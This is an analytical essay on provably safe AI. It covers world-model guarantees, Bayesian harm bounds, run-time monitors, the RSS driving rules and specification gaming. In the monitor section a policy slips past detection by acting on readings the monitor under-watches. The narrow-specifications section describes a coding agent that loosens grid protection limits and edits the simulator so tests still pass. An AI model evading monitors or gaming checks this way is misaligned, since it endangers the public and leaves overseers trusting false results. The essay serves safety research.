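The discussion of bridges came closest to Turner's argument. Omohundro observed that engineers build bridges that last for centuries by following design rules, and that an AI could prove its own bridge follows them. Another participant answered that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could follow every rule and look for the places where the rules are wrong.

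The good record of existing bridges is evidence about the designs that well-meaning engineers choose, and an AI's search may go outside that group. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary. He proposed checking all the actions open to the adversary, discarding whole regions of them at once after proving them safe. This covers every action in the model, but an adversary can also exploit physical effects that the model leaves out. In Rowhammer, an attack Omohundro himself described, an attacker reads certain memory cells over and over and can thereby flip bits in neighbouring cells, which a purely digital model of the chip treats as impossible.

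Omohundro's answer to Rowhammer was a more detailed model that includes the chip's electrical behaviour, but there is no obviously right level of detail. In 2024 a container ship lost power and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. A participant in the discussion asked how anyone could have proved that the ship would keep its power. Proving it from basic physics is hopeless, while proving it from a circuit diagram is trivial because circuit diagrams assume that power sources never fail. Omohundro conceded that people can't prevent every physical failure, but he wanted them to prove limits on how likely failures are and how much damage they can do.

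Other defenders stressed that the guaranteed-safe designs had always allowed guarantees that only limit the probability of harm. Dickson was not persuaded. He thought that even a 1% chance of producing a dangerous virus would be too high, and that a model good enough to support a guarantee with 50% confidence would have to be nearly as detailed as one that supports near-certainty. His first point is fair for catastrophes, but the second is doubtful for simpler systems, where a rough model with a wide margin often gives a useful limit.

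In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposed that artificial general intelligence should be illegal without at least quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. The comparison supports requiring numbers, but drug companies get theirs mostly from trials on patients, not from a proof about a model of the body. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) likes formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of methods, but thinks that many papers claim substantially too much for it.

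Dickson and Omohundro disagreed less than their long exchange suggests. Dickson is right that nobody can bound the error of a model of human bodies or public opinion, and some early claims for provable safety needed such a model, but many useful guarantees don't need one, as Omohundro argued correctly. One participant noted that a program's author can use a model of the program and its inputs to prove it secure against attack, but proving it harmless to everything else on the internet would require a model of every other machine, including its undiscovered bugs.

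Omohundro also cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as someone with a PhD by 2026. AI systems have since solved open research problems, so this forecast held up. But Dickson had already allowed that AI would help with proofs. He doubted that it would help with world models in time, and success at theorem proving is little evidence about whether it will.

### Listening to the most worried plausible theory

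Instead of relying on a world model written by hand, a machine could learn many models and act cautiously when they disagree. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a set of theories about the world, exactly one of which is correct. Averaging the theories' estimates of harm can hide a correct warning if most of the other estimates are low. Acting on the highest estimate is safe, but a single far-fetched theory could then block every action.

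Their compromise weighs each theory by its posterior probability, which is how plausible it is after seeing the data. For an action $x$ and data $D$, the system picks the theory

$$\tilde\tau = \arg\max_\tau\; P(\tau \mid D)\; P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau, D),$$

and uses that theory's probability of harm as its estimate. An example with invented numbers:

| Theory | Plausibility | Probability of harm | Product |
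|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| B | 9.9% | 2% | 0.00198 |
| C | 0.1% | 100% | 0.001 |

The average risk is 0.39% and the worst is 100%. Theory B has the largest product, so the rule gives 2%. A gate with a 1% limit would approve the action if it used the average but refuse it if it used the rule.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if the observations are independent draws from the same source, this estimate is eventually at least as high as the true probability of harm. The theorem gives no bound on how much data this takes. If theory C is true in the example, the rule is still dangerously wrong and needs more data. When the observations are not independent, as is usual for an agent whose actions affect what it sees, the bounds hold only with some probability, and raising that probability loosens the bounds.

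Both results assume that the true theory is among the candidates and has a probability above zero. If it isn't, the data will generally favour the candidates closest to it, and a candidate can be very close overall while missing a danger that never came up in the data. Critics of the Bayesian approach add that if the theories are neural networks trained on the same data, they may all share the same blind spot, in which case even the most pessimistic of them would not predict the danger.

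The scheme does have one advantage over a hand-written credal set. Its set of plausible theories shrinks automatically as data arrive, so the system can become less cautious over time.

### Verified control of learned models

Recent work on control has produced guarantees for small physical systems. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) uses an untrusted neural network to plan a route and a second controller to follow it. Software then calculates a region that is certain to contain every state the vehicle can reach. If the region avoids all obstacles, the plan is safe in the model.

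For a simulated quadcopter moving in two dimensions, this took about 123 seconds on average with hand-written equations of motion, and about 60 seconds when a neural network replaced them. That is fast enough for planning the next day's grid schedule, but slow for an aircraft that has to change course.

The experiment is good evidence that people can verify plans against a learned model. But the network learned from data generated by the hand-written equations, so the experiment does not measure how far either model is from a real quadcopter.

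Other researchers try to include that distance in the guarantee. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn models that people can analyse formally, and points to methods for measuring the error a learned model introduces by simplifying the environment. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) belongs to a line of research in which an agent explores, learns how its environment responds and gets an approximate guarantee for its policy. "Probably approximately" usually means that, with high confidence, violations are rare among situations like those in the sample.

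That is an average, and a search can still find the cases where the model is wrong. A supporter of davidad's approach gave chess as an example. The rules of chess are much easier to learn than good play, so people could train a network on the rules, estimate the fraction of positions where it errs, and use it to verify a stronger chess program. But he admitted that the chess program might aim for exactly the positions where the network is wrong. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) already cites research on attacks against the world models of systems that predict the results of an action before taking it.

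ACAS X, a system that warns aircraft of collisions, is an older example of verified control in use. Researchers published a formal verification of it in 2015, and a participant in the Dickson debate cited the system. Another participant read the paper and found that the proof covered part of the problem and assumed that the aircraft respond correctly to instructions. The researchers analysed many of the remaining issues by simulation. A collision-avoidance system also has only a few instructions to give, which leaves little room for a search to find the model's errors.

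### Watching for a mismatch

Bian and Abate's theorem suggests that the run-time monitors in the guaranteed-safe designs could work well against Jenner's policy. The theorem applies to any observer, so a monitor that receives the same readings as the policy can distinguish the world model from reality as well as the policy can.

In the frequency example, the policy acts only on a count that has a 1 in 10,000 chance under the model. A monitor that raises the alarm at any count with a chance of 1 in 100 or less will go off whenever the policy is about to act. If the model is right, the monitor will also raise a false alarm in 1% of periods.

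The policy can choose what to watch. Suppose the monitor has to cover 1,000 independent readings and the operator wants false alarms in only 1% of periods. Each reading then gets a threshold of about 1 in 100,000, which is stricter than the policy's own. About 21% of the time, the policy would wreck the grid after four weeks without this reading setting off an alarm. A credal set that includes the true frequency would have stopped the policy before it ran.

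A monitor cannot prevent harm when the harm is the first sign of a mismatch. If the unmodelled control message shuts down a power station, the monitor will detect the model's error only once the power is out. In such cases the operator has to restrict the policy beforehand, for example by allowing only messages that engineers have already tested on the real grid. This shrinks $\Pi$, the set of policies over which the model has to be accurate, but it also rules out any better schedule that uses an untested message.

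## Specifying harm and human intent

If the proof checker has no bugs and the world model is exactly right, every plan with a valid proof does what the specification requires. The remaining danger is that people specified the wrong thing.

### A safe distance between two cars

Road traffic is one of the few areas where engineers have tried to define safe behaviour exactly. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model developed at Mobileye. RSS turns the legal duty of care into rules for cars. That duty requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. For example, a car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly, and it must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

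They wanted a formal model because test driving can't supply enough evidence. Showing that a car has at most a one in a billion chance of causing a death per hour would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

The rule about hitting cars from behind becomes a minimum distance. Suppose the car in front brakes at up to $b_{\max}$. The car behind takes $\rho$ seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to $a$, and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or more. If the rear car's speed is $v_r$ and the front car's is $v_f$, the safe distance is

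$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}},$$

or zero if this is negative. Take two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 3 m/s², and braking of at least 4 and at most 8 m/s². The distance is then

$$15 + 0.375 + 124.03 - 56.25 \approx 83.2 \text{ metres}.$$

The rear car covers about 15 metres before it brakes and another 124 while braking, and the front car needs 56 metres to stop.

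If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must brake once its response time has passed, or stay stopped if it is already stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that follows this rule never hits the car ahead, as long as the car ahead doesn't reverse or brake harder than $b_{\max}$. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalized the model in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine control decisions with continuous motion, and proved that no collisions occur along the direction of the lane.

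But somebody has to choose $b_{\max}$, since the rear car can't know how good the other car's brakes are. The choice makes a large difference. The last column below assumes a lane full of cars 4.5 metres long, all at 30 m/s and exactly the safe distance apart.

| Hardest braking assumed of the front car | Safe distance | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 64.4 m | 1,570 |
| 8 m/s² | 83.2 m | 1,230 |
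| 10 m/s² | 94.4 m | 1,090 |
| No limit | 139.4 m | 750 |

If the rear car allows for 8 m/s² and the front car brakes at 10, the rear car may hit it at about 34 km/h even if it followed the rule exactly. RSS permits this because it is meant to ensure that a car never *causes* an accident, which is a weaker goal than never being in one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the numbers. The whole model tries to separate assertive driving from aggressive driving, and *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly argues that where that line falls depends on what a particular society accepts.

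A car that stays parked always satisfies the distance rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues know this, so they treat usefulness as a separate goal. The rule also covers only the car in front, so a driver who keeps 83 metres back but refuses to make way for an ambulance behind still satisfies it.

An obvious repair is to add a duty towards the vehicle behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered requiring a car to speed up a little when another approaches fast from behind, but found that this could contradict the duty to brake for the car ahead. Under their rules, a car can work out its duty towards every other car separately and obey the strictest. With the extra duty, it would have to consider all the cars together, and the proof would need a different technique. A specification can therefore leave out something its author has thought of because including it would make the proof too hard.

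### What happens to values that an objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this kind of omission mathematically. In its model, people value every attribute in a list, but the agent's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another.

If the agent maximizes its objective and settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, so it wouldn't yet have reached the maximum.

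Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can end up worse off by an arbitrarily large amount if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and a condition called compactness holds. Compactness means roughly that, however bad an outcome you pick, if you keep changing the world in any one direction, you eventually reach a state that is either impossible or worse than that outcome.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, thinks this is the wrong condition. It excludes any scale of value with a worst possible level, although over-optimization can clearly happen on such a scale. And where compactness does hold, people may still gain. Suppose they value happiness $x$ and beauty $y$ equally, neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to

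$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

The best total is about 6.6, with $x$ and $y$ both at 3.3. An agent that maximizes happiness alone ends with $x = 4.25$ and $y = 0$, for a total of 4.25. This total is lower than the initial 6 if the world started with 3 of each, but slightly higher than the initial 4 if it started with 2 of each.

Neth instead assumes that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that every possible world in which it falls to the minimum is worse than today's. Under this assumption, maximizing the objective eventually makes things worse than they are now. The assumption seems plausible for most things that people would forget to put in a specification.

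These results concern an agent that keeps trying to increase its objective, whereas a plan gains nothing by exceeding a gate's threshold. In Neth's example, if a plan passes when happiness is at least 3, beauty can be anywhere from 0 to about 3.6, so the gate neither lowers beauty nor protects it. A threshold of 4 limits beauty to at most 2, and a threshold of 4.2 limits it to only 0.7. A very demanding gate therefore forces down whatever it omits, much as maximization does.

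The original argument applies again once the agent looks for the most useful plan that passes. Any attribute missing from both the gate and the usefulness objective will fall to its minimum if lowering it helps the objective. For example, a power grid operator might limit total outage hours and ask for the cheapest schedule. Neither requirement concerns who loses power, so the schedule may give every permitted outage to the same remote town.

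Mentioning every attribute isn't enough if the agent weighs them wrongly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, give the example of an AI that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals and the satisfaction of customers. An objective can increase with both and still be highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is zero. The paper shows only that such objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

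A gate has an advantage here because people can set a separate minimum for each attribute. The restaurant's owner could require at least 200 meals and an average satisfaction rating of four out of five, without deciding how many meals one rating point is worth.

### When a proxy cannot be gamed

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) compare a true objective with a proxy, an objective that stands in for it, as an imperfect specification does. They call the pair hackable if the proxy and the true objective rank at least two policies in opposite orders.

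Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the proxy rewards only the attic and bedroom, the proxy and the true reward are unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, they are hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, but lower on the true reward.

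Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may use any policy, including one that chooses actions at random, a pair of objectives is unhackable only if the two rank all policies identically or one of them scores all policies the same. Restricting the agent to policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't change this. But if the set of policies is finite and they don't all behave the same way, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

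For a gate that judges fixed plans, "unhackable" would mean that every passing plan is at least as good as every plan that fails:

$$\min_{\text{passing } p} V(p) \;\ge\; \max_{\text{failing } p} V(p),$$

where $V$ is a plan's true value. Hardly any real gate could satisfy this. A gate that refuses one excellent plan because the AI couldn't find a proof violates it, provided that some passing plan is less good. But that refusal is only a missed opportunity. To be safe, a gate needs something weaker, namely that

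$$V(p) \ge v_0 \quad \text{for every passing plan } p,$$

where $v_0$ is the lowest value that people would accept.

The impossibility theorem doesn't rule this out. It also depends on scores that are averages of rewards, and a test such as "the probability of harm is below 1 in 10,000" isn't that kind of score. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition's condition for an unhackable proxy "clearly too restrictive". Skalse and colleagues also list constrained reinforcement learning, in which an agent pursues its reward within fixed limits, as a possible alternative to plain reward maximization.

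So a safe gate is mathematically possible. It is much less clear that people can write the condition that makes every passing plan acceptable.

### Is there a short description of the worst outcomes?

Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, would limit proof to software. Dougherty prefers to apply it to "pure functions", programs whose output depends only on their input and which change nothing else, such as a sorting program. A formula can capture what people want from these programs. Dougherty expects a specification of human values to fail when an agent optimizes hard against it, and has similar doubts about specifications in mechanical engineering.

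On this view, proofs are one of several layers of defence. People would use them to harden software that society depends on, and to build containers that let an AI affect the world only by submitting code it has proved correct.

This fits the record of verified software well, but limiting proofs to software doesn't remove the question of harm. A proof that a file-transfer program copies every byte correctly still holds when the file is a stolen weapon design, so someone has to decide, separately from the proof, which files the program may transfer.

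davidad is more hopeful because he asks for less than a full account of human values. He conjectures that there is a property $Q$ of possible futures with

$$\text{everything an idealized humanity would endorse} \;\Rightarrow\; Q \;\Rightarrow\; \text{AI does not kill everyone}.$$

$Q$ would be weaker than human values as a whole but stronger than bare survival. People would need to understand it, and an AI would need to be able to guarantee it in practice.

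Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a reason to doubt that any short description will do. They consider an extremely capable agent that maximizes a fixed objective defined over outcomes, and calculate how many bits of information about people's preferences the objective must contain to be safe:

$$\text{bits} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\, D(v \,\|\, q).$$

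Here $v$ is the lowest safe value on a scale from 0 to 1, and $q$ is slightly more than the average value that results when a capable agent pursues an arbitrary goal. $D$ measures how much $v$ and $q$ differ, in bits, and $p$ is the chance that the agent can bring about the most attainable single outcome. If $v$ is 0.5 and $q$ is 0.001, $D$ is about 4 bits. If $p$ is also one in a billion, the objective needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Marklund and colleagues expect it to need far more, because describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and the agent would need millions or billions of alternatives in case some prove unattainable.

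The calculation assumes that knowing the value of one outcome tells you nothing about any other. But people write specifications as general rules, and a single rule such as "no two trains may occupy the same stretch of track" excludes an enormous number of outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues also argue that grouping outcomes with the same value won't help much if all the outcomes in a group are about equally attainable. But an agent can nearly always reach some outcome in a broad group such as "nobody dies because of this plan", for instance by doing nothing. $p$ is then close to 1 and the minimum falls to about 4 bits, which no longer rules out a short specification. The difficulty therefore depends on whether a few broad concepts separate the acceptable futures from the catastrophic ones, as davidad conjectures they do.

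His hope rests on natural abstractions, concepts that very different minds would find useful for describing the world. His main candidate is the boundary, which Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant have tried to formalize. A boundary, such as a cell's membrane or a person's skin, separates a living thing from its surroundings, and many of the worst harms involve breaking through one.

A specification that forbids breaking the skin would rule out vaccination, so it needs an exception for consent and a definition of consent that excludes patients the AI has deceived. It also has to forbid cutting off a city's food supply, which breaks nobody's skin. Every extension makes the specification safer but harder to satisfy, and davidad needs one that is both sufficient and achievable.

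Critics also worry that most ways of avoiding a formally defined catastrophe would still be very unpleasant. davidad's answer is to discourage unnecessary side effects. In some of the futures that the world model predicts without the AI's intervention, the AI's goal comes true anyway. The AI's plan should make the world resemble those futures as closely as possible. If the goal is to halve power cuts, most of those futures would contain mild weather or better maintenance, and very few would contain a ban on electric heating.

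Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gives this idea some support. They show that any gain in an agent's objective is a real gain if the agent holds constant every attribute the objective omits and the objective matches people's values for the rest.

One critic replied that people want many things outside the specification to stay very likely, and that the penalty would discourage an AI from securing those too. The approach also seems weak for ambitious goals. Futures in which a city goes ten years without a power cut may be so rare that many of them involve something strange, such as most residents having left.

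### Having an AI draft the specification

Others propose having AI systems help write specifications, which people would then review. This would save a lot of work, but the review could become the bottleneck. ARIA warns that AI-generated work is outpacing auditing methods designed for human authors.

An AI can make the review easier by choosing its questions well. Suppose it has drafted 1,000 definitions of an acceptable power schedule. It looks for a schedule that half the drafts allow and half forbid, and asks the operators whether they would accept it. Each answer eliminates about half the drafts, so ten questions are enough to leave one, and 20 would do the same for a million.

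The method works only if one of the drafts is right. If no draft accounts for which towns lose power, the AI has no reason to ask about it, and the operators may not think of it either.

Watching what people do cannot fully replace asking them. Cross and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that nobody can deduce an irrational agent's preferences from its behaviour alone. For example, an operator who keeps running an old transformer may think the risk is acceptable or may have forgotten the transformer exists.

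It seems more useful to have an AI attack the draft by searching for plans that would pass but that the operators would hate. People are much better at objecting to a concrete plan than at noticing a missing clause. The audit in the SWE-Proof experiment was an attack of this kind, and it exposed many faulty specifications even for software repairs, where the intended behaviour is fairly clear. Marklund and colleagues accept that people can usually fix any particular failure once they know about it, but think there are too many possible failures to list beforehand.

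Research on correcting reward functions suggests a more modest target. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a repaired reward function is unhackable for a set of just two policies, the best one under the repaired function and a reference policy. If the new policy scores higher than the reference under the repaired function, it is no worse under the true one. This doesn't guarantee that the new policy is good, but it might be enough for an operator who already has an acceptable way of running a grid.

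People can also keep revising a specification while the system is in use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can work, but only under strong assumptions. With no limits on how the agent behaves, the best guarantee comes from switching it off immediately, because it might ruin an attribute that its objective omits for a tiny gain in that objective. If the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react, they can make steady progress by repeatedly giving it a new objective built from the attributes that matter most at that moment.

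Neth objects that people would have to measure the attributes they left out, which they often omitted because they couldn't measure them. Neth suggests watching for signs that things are getting worse, and stopping if they do. That is sensible for a restaurant, where a bad week does little lasting damage, but it comes too late for irreversible harm.

davidad's plan, as he describes it in *A list of core AI safety problems*, includes a timer that shuts the AI down periodically so that people can change course. The specification then has a smaller job, which is to keep most people "physically and mentally intact" until the next revision. The word "mentally" matters because people whom an AI has manipulated may approve a bad specification at every review.

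### Narrow specifications for narrow tasks

A more common position, between Dougherty's and davidad's, is to give each system a small task and a specification for that task alone. Neth describes the underlying dilemma. Nobody can write down a broad account of what matters, though it may be accurate, and the narrow account that people can write down leaves out most of what they care about. Skalse and colleagues similarly conclude that if an agent can use any policy, a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable as a proxy for broad human values.

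The idea works best when the system can do very little. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction where an AI controls two switches, giving four settings. Both trains should go straight, and they will crash if both turn. If training allows the AI to disagree with people about even one of the four settings, the AI may rate the crash highest.

Twenty switches have over a million possible settings, so to exclude this possibility, training would have to keep the share of disagreements below one in a million. A proof of the rule that no two trains may occupy the same stretch of track covers every setting. The AI can still send trains the slow way round, but it controls only the switches, so it has few other ways to do harm without breaking the rule.

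Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its objective, to have few outages and pass regular simulation tests, seems narrow. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits and then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The grid has fewer outages for a while, but a much higher risk of a catastrophic blackout.

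Although the task was narrow, the agent could rewrite any part of the software. If it could only choose how much power each station produces every half hour, it could not change the limits or the simulator. The specification would still omit some things the agent could affect, such as which towns lose power and how much warm water a station releases into a river. But engineers can list most of them, because they know what a power station does.

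The engineers can then use a rough version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy by requiring every quantity they measure to stay within the range it has had over the past ten years. This rule would block some improvements and wouldn't protect anything that nobody measures, but the engineers wouldn't have to decide in advance exactly how much each quantity matters.

A narrow specification for one machine also doesn't cover what many machines do together. Suppose regulators, wanting to be as safe as possible, write a distance rule that sets no limit on how hard the car in front might brake. Every car then keeps 139 metres back, and no car hits another from behind. If a wildfire forces 10,000 cars to leave a town by a single lane at 30 m/s, the evacuation takes more than 13 hours, compared with about 8 at the 83-metre distance. Every car has a valid proof that it followed the rule, even if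 it is still in the queue when the fire arrives.
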